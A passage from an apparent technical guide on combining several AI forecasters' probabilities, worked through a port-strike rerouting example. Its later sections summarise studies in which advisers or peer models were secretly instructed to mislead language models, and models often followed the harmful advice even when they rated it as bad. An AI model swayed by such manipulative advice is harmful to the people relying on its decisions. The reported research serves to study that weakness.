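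These tests added bots in order of rank, without checking whether their errors differed. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement one another. At least one developer already tries this. The developer of the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament, which came 11th, included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with the other models'.

### Weighting climate models that share code

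Climate scientists have a similar problem. Research groups borrow code from one another, so two climate models with different names can give nearly the same projections. Counting every model equally gives extra weight to code that many groups use.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) proposed a solution in *A Climate Model Projection Weighting Scheme Accounting for Performance and Interdependence*. Before rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, model i gets

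e^(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ e^(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

where the sum covers every other model j. Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and past observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The numerator favors models that match the observations. Each near-copy adds almost 1 to the denominator, so a model with one near-copy gets about half the weight it would get alone. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how large a distance has to be to matter.

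Suppose the agent consults four equally accurate forecasters, A, B, C and a new near-copy of B. If the similarity term is 0.9 for B and its near-copy and 0.1 for every other pair, A and C each get 31% of the weight, while B and its near-copy get 19% each. With equal weights, B and its near-copy would together get 50% instead of 38%.

Weighting can change the result noticeably. *Reduced Global Warming from CMIP6 Projections When Weighting Models by Performance and Independence* (Brunner et al., 2020) applied this approach to a recent generation of climate models. Under a high-emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C, relative to 1995–2014, mainly because some models that projected strong warming matched past observations poorly.

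Weighting forecasters unequally can also do harm. *Risks of Model Weighting in Multimodel Climate Projections* (Weigel et al., 2010) showed that badly chosen weights can lose more accuracy than the best weights would gain, and concluded that equal weights may be safer for many purposes. Climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to check their weights, and good performance on past climate doesn't guarantee accurate projections. A forecasting agent is in a better position because it can check its weights within months.

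An agent should measure Sᵢⱼ between two forecasters' differences from a strong reference forecast, as it does when estimating correlated errors. It shouldn't use their raw forecasts, because two excellent forecasters will resemble each other simply by being right. When it knows that two forecasters use the same model and search tool, it can skip the formula and average their forecasts first, as it does with repeated runs of one forecaster.

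### Updating weights as results arrive

An agent can adjust its weights after each result instead of refitting them from scratch. In the *multiplicative weights* method, which grew out of Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994), the agent multiplies each forecaster's weight by

e^(−η × Brier score)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The *learning rate* η controls how fast they change. If A, B and C start with equal weights, η is 0.5 and the port settles, the update is:

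| | Forecast | Brier score | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.726 | 0.310 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.783 | 0.334 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.835 | 0.356 |

If there had been a strike, the weights would have been 0.343, 0.334 and 0.323. One outcome changes the weights only slightly, which is appropriate because it is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

With η at 0.5, the weighted mean's total Brier score can't exceed the best single forecaster's by more than ln(3)/0.5, or 2.2, whatever the outcomes. This limit averages 0.022 per question over 100 questions, which is too loose to be useful, but only 0.0022 over 1,000.

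The guarantee is only relative to the best single forecaster, although an average of several is often more accurate. The method also ignores correlations between forecasters' errors. If B's Brier score is better than A's by 0.01 on average, B's weight will be about 150 times A's after 1,000 questions, even if their errors are independent and the agent should use both.

A better approach is to update the weights on pooling rules instead of on forecasters. The agent can start with equal weight on three rules, such as the plain mean of all forecasters, the mean with fitted weights, and B alone. It then updates each rule's weight using that rule's Brier scores. The guarantee then limits how much worse the agent can do than the best of these rules.

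Forecasters also change. If the agent redistributes 1% of the total weight equally among all forecasters after every update, a forecaster that was poor for years but has recently improved can regain weight quickly. When the agent starts a new track record for a new version of a forecaster, it should reset that forecaster's weight too.

Slow feedback makes this harder. If an agent asks for five forecasts a week and each question takes eight weeks to resolve, 40 are always unresolved. The agent can keep a guarantee by maintaining 41 separate sets of weights and using them in turn, so that each set gets the result of its last question before its next one. But the shortfall that the guarantee permits then grows from 2.2 to about 90, which makes it almost worthless. If the forecasters' relative accuracy is stable, a single set of weights still works, but it learns from each forecast only after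 the question resolves.

The agent must also fit each forecast's weights only to outcomes known at the time. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* does this and never recalculates old forecasts with newer weights. A backtest that breaks this rule will make the updates look more accurate than they would have been.

Questions that resolve quickly supply most of the early feedback, so the first updates to the weights favor forecasters that are good at short-term questions. An agent that also needs long-term forecasts should keep separate weights for them. It could update those weights sooner by scoring forecasts against later market prices instead of outcomes, but that would reward forecasters for predicting what traders will believe, even when the traders are wrong.

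When forecasters make several forecasts about one dispute, the agent should update their weights only once, using each forecaster's average score. Suppose A gave 0.80 and C gave 0.60 on each of eight dates before a settlement. Updating once on the average scores reduces A's weight relative to C's by 13%. Updating once for each date would reduce it by 67%, although the agent has seen only one settlement.

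### When to use equal, shrunken or fitted weights

The break-even number n₀ also shows how far to trust fitted weights. The agent can mix them with equal weights:

weight = s × fitted weight + (1 − s) × equal weight, where s = n/(n + n₀)

This is the same kind of shrinkage the agent uses for short track records. When n equals n₀, fitted and equal weights are about equally accurate on average, and the mixture is more accurate than either.

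To calculate n₀, the agent needs a guess for G, the most that the best weights could gain over equal ones. It can estimate G from other groups of forecasters with long records, using separate questions for fitting and testing. For the AIA system and the market price, G was roughly 0.001. With three forecasters, a Brier score of 0.15 and a G of 0.002, n₀ is 150, which gives the following rule:

| Independent shared questions | Share of fitted weights, s | Weights to use |
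|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | Under about 20% | Equal |
| 40 to 600 | About 20% to 80% | Shrunken |
| More than 600 | Over 80% | Fitted |

Before applying the rule, the agent should merge near-copies and drop any forecaster that fails the test for joining the average. It should also set negative weights to zero unless it has thousands of questions and the negative weights improve forecasts on questions it didn't use for fitting.

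Suppose A, B and C have all forecast the same 60 past disputes, and the fitted weights are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. With n₀ at 150, s is 0.29, and the shrunken weights are 0.27, 0.41 and 0.32. If we average the forecasters' shifts from the base rate with these weights and keep the effective number of forecasters at 1.5, the probability of a strike is still 0.88. Even the fully fitted weights would give 0.86.

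The weights matter more when the forecasters disagree. If A's corrected forecast had been 0.10 instead of 0.80, the plain mean would have been 0.47 and the agent would not have rerouted the shipment. With the shrunken weights, the mean would have been 0.51, just enough to justify rerouting.

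## Adding the agent's own evidence without counting anything twice

Pooling the three forecasts gave a 0.88 probability of a strike. So far the agent has contributed only the 20% base rate. Suppose it also has a message the forecasters haven't seen, in which the port's scheduling office confirms a berth and a crew for its shipment. The office is less likely to send such a message when a strike is coming, so the message should lower the probability.

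### Another system's probability as evidence

Morris set out the Bayesian approach in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974). The decision maker treats an expert's stated probability as evidence, like a reading from an instrument. To update on it, they multiply the odds of a strike by the probability of getting that report if a strike is coming, divided by the probability of getting it if a settlement is coming.

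Suppose A has forecast 500 past deadlines, of which 100 ended in strikes and 400 in settlements. It stated about 90% before 32 of the strikes and 8 of the settlements, so that forecast is 16 times as likely before a strike as before a settlement (32% against 2%). The base rate gives odds of 100 to 400, or 0.25, for a strike. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 4, or a probability of 0.80. Recalibration gives the same answer, because strikes followed 32 of the 40 times A stated about 90%.

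The two methods give different answers once the agent has evidence of its own. Suppose the scheduling office sends a confirmation before 10% of strikes and 40% of settlements. Receiving one divides the odds of a strike by 4, from 0.25 to 0.0625, or a probability of about 6%. If A's report is still 16 times as likely before a strike as before a settlement, it raises those odds to 1, a probability of 50%, whereas an agent that adopted A's corrected 0.80 would ignore the confirmation.

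In this example, A's corrected forecasts are calibrated across all deadlines but not across the ones for which the office sent a confirmation. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* argues more generally that one can't usefully define an expert's calibration without reference to the decision maker.

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) works through a similar case with a weather forecaster. It assumes that the forecaster's log odds of rain average 1 before rain and −1 before dry weather, each with a variance of 1.25. An investigator who starts at 50% should then treat a stated 67% as 75%, and a stated 82% as 92%. By the same formula, an investigator who starts at 20% should move to 43% after hearing 67%.

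### Multiplying the odds

The Bayesian method requires knowing how a forecaster would have answered under each outcome, which an agent can't know for a new forecaster. Morris offered a shortcut in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977). If the expert is calibrated, the decision maker multiplies the expert's probabilities for an uncertain quantity by its own, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, this means multiplying the expert's odds by its own.

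In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues defend the same rule, which they call Upco. In one of their examples, a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. Upco gives 99.8%, because it's very unlikely that both misjudged the case. Averaging the two would make the first doctor less confident, even though the colleague agrees.

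Upco assumes that the two opinions rest on separate evidence and that 50% is what someone with no evidence would say. The second assumption is wrong for the port, where the base rate is 20%. Easwaran and colleagues handle such cases by dividing out the shared starting point:

new odds = own odds × forecaster's odds / shared starting odds

The agent's own probability, after the message but before any forecasts, is 0.06, and the pooled forecast of 0.88 has odds of 7.5. Three ways of combining them give very different results:

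| Method | Calculation | Probability of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.06 + 0.88) / 2 | 0.47 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.0625 × 7.5 = 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Multiply and divide out the base rate | 0.0625 × 7.5 / 0.25 = 1.9 | 0.65 |

Only the third method leads the agent to reroute the shipment. Multiplying the odds without the correction counts the 20% base rate twice, once in the agent's estimate and once in the forecasts. Averaging gives the agent's 6% as much weight as the pooled forecast, although the agent's only evidence beyond the base rate is one message.

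The 0.65 holds only if the office sends confirmations at the stated rates, the forecasters' signals have a correlation of 0.5, and the message is independent of what the forecasters found, given the outcome. If the office had instead sent the same confirmation to every customer and all three forecasters had read about it, their forecasts would already account for it, and the agent should stay at 0.88.

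*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* criticizes Morris's multiplicative rule because the rule gives the decision maker no way to express how its own assessment depends on the expert's. Allowing for that dependence brings back the difficult judgments that the rule was supposed to avoid. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, show that a weighted average that includes the decision maker's own probability can also follow from Bayes' rule when the decision maker knows only what the experts say on average, which is less than an agent knows if it has each forecaster's track record.

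Multiplying odds can also produce too extreme a forecast when part of the outcome is pure chance. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people draw a coin from an urn that contains fair coins and coins that land heads two times in three. Each has separate evidence about which kind they drew, and each gives heads a 60% chance. Multiplying the odds gives 69%, which is higher than the chance of heads for any coin in the urn. They should instead combine their opinions about which kind of coin it is, which gives 63%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes Dietrich's result that applying Upco to opinions about chances like these in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Forecasting a strike may be similar if the strike depends on a close ballot that nobody can predict.

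### When to adopt a forecast unchanged

Philosophers have studied when someone should adopt another person's probability unchanged. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) distinguishes an "expert" from a "guru". An expert has all your information and more, and uses it well. If a weather forecaster who is an expert in this sense gives rain a 60% chance, you should too.

A guru has equally good judgment but lacks information you have. In Elga's example, you have been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. You should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if told about the seeding.

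When the agent has a private message that a good forecaster hasn't seen, it should treat the forecaster as a guru at most, deferring to the forecast it would give if it had the message. The agent can get that forecast by adding the message to the prompt and asking again. If the message is confidential, the agent can ask a conditional question, though AI systems are weaker at those, or make its own estimate of the message's effect, as in the calculation above.

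Elga thinks full deference is rarely justified, even to a guru. If a forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that something was wrong with the forecaster. You should also not be certain that you can recognize good advisers.

Adopting one forecast unchanged also isn't enough when there are two experts. Suppose you and both experts agree on 70%, and each expert then finds separate evidence and moves to 80%. By Easwaran and colleagues' formula, you should move to 87%.

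### Disagreement between equals

Elga also discusses disagreement with a peer, meaning someone you expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree. If you and a peer watch a horse race and are each confident that a different horse won, then according to Elga's *equal weight view*, you should think you are no more likely to be right than your peer is.

Suppose instead that you could be 70% confident of being right in each such disagreement. After many races, you would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any results. Elga considers this absurd, and the same argument applies to an agent that favors its own estimates. The agent needs resolved questions before it can conclude that it forecasts better than B.

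On the rival right-reasons view, whichever party judged the evidence correctly may keep its original judgment. This is little help to an agent that doesn't yet know which party did.

One objection to equal weight is that it would leave people with no opinion on any controversial question. Elga replies that people on opposite sides of a moral or political dispute usually disagree about many related questions too, so they don't regard each other as peers. Another objection is that some answers are too absurd to deserve equal weight. If you calculate that each person's share of a modest restaurant bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you shouldn't split the difference. Elga replies that your confidence should match how often you would expect to be right when a friend's answer looks that absurd.

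An agent that has logged its own estimates can measure this. Suppose the agent and B were on opposite sides of 50% for 40 past deadlines, and B was on the right side 24 times. The agent should start from a 60% chance that B is right in their next disagreement, then adjust for anything unusual about the case.

The equal weight view is less useful when the agent and the forecaster agree. Elga accepts that 99 peers who independently reached the same answer should outweigh your own view, and mentions only in a note that you would have to allow for peers who didn't reach it independently. If the agent runs on the same model as B, they may agree because they made the same mistake.

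### Removing the overlap

To avoid counting evidence twice, the agent needs to know what each forecast already includes. It can proceed as follows:

1. Before opening any forecast, record its own probability and the evidence for it.
2. Ask each forecaster for its base rate, its sources with their dates, and any other forecasts it read.
3. Trace each source to its origin. Three articles that rewrite one press release count as one piece of evidence.
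4. Start from the base rate and update it once on the evidence that everyone shares.
5. Divide each forecaster's corrected odds by the result, then combine what remains using the correlated-signals formula.
6. Multiply by the likelihood ratio of any evidence that only the agent has.

If only A and B share a source, the agent should apply the same method to those two first, and then add C.

The first step matters because agents can find it hard to move away from forecasts they inherit. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had agents forecast news events over a simulated three months, with new articles arriving each day. In one experiment, every agent started with the forecasts of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus. The stronger models improved on these, but none reached the score for making no forecasts, even though the agents could see that their resolved forecasts were scoring badly.

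In a second version of the port example, the agent has a news article instead of a private message. The article reports that the union rejected the port operator's offer, and all three forecasters cite it. Suppose such a rejection is six times as likely before a strike as before a settlement. The article alone then raises the odds of a strike from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 0.60.

| | Corrected forecast | Odds | Odds divided by 1.5 |
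|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.80 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| Forecaster B | 0.70 | 2.33 | 1.56 |
| Forecaster C | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

C's forecast adds no evidence beyond the article. If the rest of A's and B's evidence is separate, the combined odds are 1.5 × 2.67 × 1.56, or 6.2, a probability of 0.86. If what remains of the three forecasts still has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the models share training data, the probability falls to 0.75.

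Both figures are below the earlier 0.88, which assumed a correlation of 0.5 to allow for overlap without identifying any. An agent that treated the article as its own new evidence and added it to the 0.88 would get 0.98. If it also treated the three forecasts as independent, it would count the article four times and get 0.999. At the original price, the agent should reroute whichever of these figures it uses. If the threshold were 90%, counting the article twice would lead it to reroute when it shouldn't.

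A second reading of the same evidence can still be useful, because it checks the first reader's judgment. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists who share all their data. Each is certain that the data justify either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and is 75% sure that 60% is right, so each says 55%. If they judge independently, their agreement should make them 90% sure that 60% is right, which raises the chance of rain to 58%. Agreement from more meteorologists could never raise it above 60%.

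### Reading the reasons

The agent needs the forecasters' explanations to find the overlap, but reading them creates another way to count evidence twice. Suppose A mentions in its explanation that the union has begun registering members for strike pay. If the agent has already used A's 0.80, it shouldn't raise the probability again for the strike pay registration, because A's forecast already reflects it. The agent could instead set A's number aside and update on the facts A found.

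An explanation can also reveal a mistake. If A read about the rejected offer in an article about last year's talks, the agent should point this out and ask A for a new forecast, or leave A out.

An explanation can also persuade the agent without giving it new evidence. A page that lists five signs of a strike looks stronger than one sentence about a rejected offer, but all five signs may come from the same article. To guard against this, the agent can reduce each explanation to a list of factual claims with sources and dates, then update only on the claims that are new. It can test whether this helps by forecasting past questions twice, once from the lists and once from the full explanations. If the full explanations move its forecasts further without improving its scores, the agent should use only the lists.

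Elga's view is about how far to move toward someone's opinion when you haven't heard their reasons, or have heard them and aren't convinced. It doesn't excuse anyone from listening to arguments, but it does mean the agent should still give weight to a forecaster with a good record, even if its explanation is poor.

### Forecasters that have read each other

Overlap is harder to see when forecasters have exchanged forecasts before reporting. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, you give an event 80%, and two peers with separate evidence each give it 60%. Multiplying the three odds gives 90%. But if the two peers talk first and apply the same rule, each moves to 69%. Multiplying your odds by both of their new odds then counts each peer's evidence twice and gives 95%. Taking the square root of each peer's new odds before multiplying gives each peer a weight of one half and brings the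 answer back to 90%.

A shared average creates the same problem. Suppose A, B and C all see their average of 0.70 and move halfway toward it, to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. They now agree more closely, but none of them has learned anything new about the port. The agent should keep using the first round, because treating the second as three new forecasts, independent of the first three, would raise its probability from 0.88 to 0.995.

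*FutureSim* tested what happens when agents see a shared average. Three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 forecast the same events, and each could see the group's current combined forecast but nothing else from the others. Their forecasts converged over time, even though the scoring rewarded agents for adding information the group lacked. Forecasts from copies that ran separately drifted apart. The agents that saw the average were about as accurate as those that ran alone, so their closer agreement did not indicate greater accuracy.

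An agent can also count its own evidence twice when another forecaster repeats its forecast. In the version with the private message, suppose the agent publishes its 0.65 and a fourth forecaster, with no evidence of its own, repeats the number. If the agent treats this as independent confirmation, its probability rises to 0.93.

### Information cascades

Errors can spread further when agents act one after another. Suppose 100 agents each have a shipment due at the same port, and a strike and a settlement are equally likely beforehand. Each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The agent can see whether earlier agents rerouted, but not their clues.

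The first agent follows its clue. The second agent makes the same choice if its clue points the same way. Otherwise the two clues cancel out, and it may as well follow its own. Once the first two agents have made the same choice, the third should copy them whichever way its own clue points, because two clues outweigh one. The third agent's choice therefore reveals nothing about its clue, which leaves the fourth in the same position. This is an *information cascade*, in which later agents sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy the others.

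The first two clues are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they cancel out, and the process starts again with the next two agents. The cascade is therefore wrong about 16% of the time (9/58), no matter how many agents join it. If the agents had shared their clues instead, the majority of 21 clues would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. An agent that sees all 100 reroute should be 84% sure of a strike, the same as if it had seen only the first two.

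Publishing probabilities instead of decisions can prevent this. If the first two clues point to a strike, the first agent states 70% and the second states 84%. A third agent with a contrary clue states 70%, and later agents can work out what its clue was only if they know that each agent had seen the earlier forecasts. A reader who took 70%, 84% and 70% as three independent forecasts would get 97%, when the three clues together justify only 70%.

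A forecast's *provenance*, a record of where it came from, should therefore travel with it. For each forecast, the record should include:

- the forecaster's version and the time of the forecast
- the base rate and the original sources
- every other forecast it read, including shared averages
- its own probability before it read them

With this record, the agent can recover the probabilities that forecasters gave before they saw each other's. Without it, the agent should treat forecasters that may have exchanged forecasts as a group whose evidence overlaps heavily. Even with the record, the agent still needs to estimate correlations from past forecasts, because a model can't list all the training data behind its judgment.

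The agent's own notes should also include their date and sources, so that the agent doesn't later count a note such as "strike likely" as separate evidence. In the *FutureSim* tests, models sometimes treated explanations they had saved earlier as established facts, and then made overconfident mistakes.

### Has AI already influenced human forecasts?

A human crowd's forecast isn't an independent check on A, B and C if the crowd's members have consulted the same models.

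Spiro looked for such influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the forecasts of the three language models he had tested (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.007). But this could happen without any influence if the crowd was learning more about the outcome and the models' forecasts were also informative about it.

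After controlling for movement toward the actual outcome, he estimated that the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way from its old forecast to the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to 7%, so the result is consistent with no influence. The crowd's forecasts also didn't become less varied across questions.

This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but his figures imply about 1,300 for 80% power, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

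Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and a crowd median hardly moves if only a few members copy a model. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, but people forecasting in early 2023 could have consulted only much older systems, which may have given different answers. The test is weak evidence about human forecasts now that more than a billion people use AI, so an agent shouldn't assume that a crowd's forecast is independent of the models it is checking.

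## Preventing over-reliance and deciding when to check

The calculations so far turn three forecasts into one probability of a strike. In many agents, though, a language model reads the forecasts along with the rest of its prompt and picks a number or an action without calculating anything. Experiments show that such models often give advice too much weight, and that they respond to its labels and length as well as its content.

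### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Neither how often an agent agrees with its advisers nor how often it follows bad advice shows whether it relies on them too much. Always agreeing with an excellent forecaster may be right, and following an adviser that is right 90% of the time may be the best policy even though it will lead to some wrong decisions.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a decision maker with a rational one that has the same information. The *reliance level* is the share of cases in which the decision maker follows the adviser's recommendation, counting only cases where its own view differs. A decision maker *over-relies* on the adviser if its reliance level is higher than the rational decision maker's, and *under-relies* if it is lower.

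In the earlier example, the agent and B were on opposite sides of 50% for 40 past deadlines, and B was right 24 times. Suppose B cited an announcement by the union in 20 of the 40 cases and was right in 18 of them. In the other 20, B cited only news reports and was right 6 times.

| Policy | Times the agent follows B | Right decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow B | 0 | 16 |
| Always follow B | 40 | 24 |
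| Follow B in a random half of cases | 20 | 20 on average |
| Follow B only when it cites the union | 20 | 32 |

At the port, each wrong decision costs 30,000 more than the right one. Always following B is over-reliance, and over the 40 deadlines it costs 240,000 more than the best policy. Following B in a random half of cases costs 360,000 more than the best policy, even though the agent follows B exactly as often as it should. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following an adviser too often or too rarely *reliance loss*, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases *discrimination loss*. Telling an agent to be more skeptical can reduce only reliance loss.

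In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. More detailed advice and explanations raised the share of cases in which people responded appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always following the advice. The extra detail changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

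An agent that receives probabilities can also move partway toward a forecast. If its own estimate is 0.30, B's corrected forecast is 0.70, and its final answer is 0.60, it has given B a weight of 0.75. The agent can compare this weight with the one that would have worked best on past questions, which it can calculate using the formula for r with its own estimate as the fallback. If the best weight is 0.50, the agent is over-relying on B.

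### How language models weigh advice

Researchers can calculate exactly how much a model should rely on an adviser if they tell the model how accurate the adviser is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model had chosen the other latitude, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a second answer without showing the first. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, the model should switch only if it was less than 60% sure of its first answer.

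| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if less sure than | Usually switched if less sure than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When the model's confidence in its answer was 75%, it usually switched its answer if an adviser no more accurate than a coin flip disagreed. Opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule justifies, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. An agent that did the same would reverse its prediction about the port after almost any forecast on the other side of 50%.

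The label on a source of advice can change a model's answer even when no track record supports the label. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions and added that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They chose that answer at random, so it was wrong about half the time. When nine "experts" were wrong, the models followed them 37% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of question. The models followed nine wrong "LLMs" 16% to 39% of the time, and "friends" had about the same effect. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, since the models missed 4% to 12% of the factual questions without any advice.

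This experiment shows that one word in the prompt can change how much weight a model gives to the same answer. A forecaster whose output describes it as a labor-relations expert could therefore gain influence that its record doesn't justify. The experiment doesn't prove over-reliance, though, because nine real experts who agreed would deserve a lot of weight.

The number of advisers and the length of their arguments also matter. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) showed a model the answers and arguments of five others, some of which they secretly instructed to defend a wrong answer. Most of the models they tested, which are now old, coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were misleading.

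Deferring to a majority can be sensible if its members are honest and independent, but deferring to an argument because it is longer is harder to defend. Lengthening a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on one set of questions, even though the questions contained enough information to answer them correctly.

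Newer models can also follow advice that they recognize as bad. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 tasks such as choosing a safe fix for a program or finding the best offer among listings that included a scam. An adviser that knew the right answer either helped the model or tried to mislead it. The models solved about 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with a helpful adviser and 31% with a harmful one.

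The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised actions from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Helpful advice averaged 0.54 and harmful advice −0.47, so the models could usually tell the two apart but often didn't act on the difference. Similarly, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback on their answers rated unhelpful assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive than helpful ones, but relied on them just as much.

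Most companies that run forecasters have no reason to mislead the agent, but one that profits from detours might. With only 24 tasks, the results for individual models are imprecise, but the average drop of 40 points is too large to be due to chance.

### Reading the forecasts or averaging them

In the AIA tests, a model that read ten forecasts and chose its own number did worse than their plain mean. For the same 498 questions, Alur and colleagues also report how often each method was as accurate as the best three runs:

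| Method | Brier score | As accurate as the best three runs |
|---|---|---|
| A model picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 | 29.7% of questions |
| A model reads all ten and chooses a number | 0.1168 | 7.8% |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 | |
| A model searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 | 33.9% |

The model that had to pick one forecast chose one of the best three about as often as a random draw would (30%, ignoring ties).

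The model that could choose any number gave outliers too much weight. Suppose nine runs put the probability of a strike at 0.60 and one puts it at 0.98. The mean is 0.64. If a model answers 0.80 because of the outlier's argument, it has given that run more than half of the weight.

The supervising agent, which did best, listed the points on which the ten runs disagreed, then searched for facts that could settle them, such as the correct base rate. The system kept the mean unless the agent had high confidence in its new forecast.

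The differences between the methods are small. If the gap between a method's score and the mean forecast's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across questions, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.0013. The model that only read the forecasts would then be about two standard errors worse than the mean forecast, and the model that searched would be about one standard error better.

A model can sometimes improve its forecast by reading other forecasts, without doing any new research. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, then showed each model the group's forecasts and reasoning and let it revise its own. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had the same background information, the log score of their median forecast improved from 0.501 to 0.481 (p = 0.017). With three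 copies of one model, it worsened from 0.525 to 0.545 (p = 0.14).

The improvement is weak evidence, because the researchers made four such comparisons and didn't adjust for the number. Still, it makes sense that different models gained more than copies did, since a copy's reasoning contains little that the model wouldn't have produced itself.

Overall, these tests suggest using the language model to look for missing facts and mistakes, and leaving the weighting to a formula.

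### What a check is worth

The agent could also check whether a strike is coming, for example by paying someone at the port to ask the union. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does.

Suppose a check always gives the right answer. At a probability of 0.45, the agent would otherwise leave the shipment alone, at an average cost of 27,000. With the check, it reroutes only if there will be a strike, which costs 0.45 × 30,000, or 13,500, on average. The check is therefore worth up to 13,500. In general, if the probability of a strike is p, a perfect check for this shipment is worth 30,000 times the smaller of p and 1 − p.

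Most real checks are less reliable. If the contact is right 80% of the time whether or not a strike is coming, the answer multiplies or divides the odds of a strike by 4. It can change the decision only if the probability beforehand is between 20% and 80%.

| How the agent got its probability | Probability | Value of a perfect check | Value of an 80% accurate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 0.20 | 6,000 | 0 |
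| Mean forecast, mixed equally with the base rate | 0.45 | 13,500 | 7,500 |
| Pooled forecasts, correlation of 0.5 | 0.88 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Pooled forecasts, treated as independent | 0.996 | 130 | 0 |

The last two rows use the same three forecasts. If a perfect check costs 1,000, an agent that allows for the correlation should buy it, while one that treats the forecasts as independent will conclude that it isn't worth the price. So ignoring correlated errors makes an agent overconfident and discourages it from buying the check that could reveal the mistake.

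The cost of a check includes the cost of any delay it causes. If waiting a day for the answer raises the cost of rerouting from 30,000 to 35,000, the perfect check at a forecast of 0.45 is worth 11,250 instead of 13,500.

The agent could instead check the forecasters. In the example of the secret talks, it thought their record was as likely to apply as not. If it could find out whether the record applied, it would reroute at a strike probability of 0.70 and leave the shipment alone at 0.20, for an average cost of 21,000. The answer is therefore worth 6,000, less than half as much as knowing whether there will be a strike. But a check on the forecasters can inform many decisions. If the same doubt applied to 100 shipments through 100 ports, one answer would be worth 600,000.

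### Too many checks and too few

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models choose the right checks. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. Each scenario states the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best action at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

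In 74 scenarios, each model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began. The test was worth its price in 42 of these. In the other 32, all the models except Sol regularly bought it anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, all six models paid 0.30 for a test that saved only 0.046 on average.

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free, because they couldn't have improved a later decision. The 80% accurate check is also useless when the agent's probability is 0.88, because even if the contact says there will be no strike, the probability only falls to 0.65 and the agent should still reroute.

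Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 8 of 42 scenarios and Qwen3.8 27B in 5. So warning models to check more often would help in some cases and waste money in many others.

Many of the mistakes did little harm. Across all their decisions, the models' choices were worse than the best action by an average of 0.2% to 8% of the gap between the best and worst actions. A real agent faces a harder problem because it has to estimate the probabilities that these scenarios provide.

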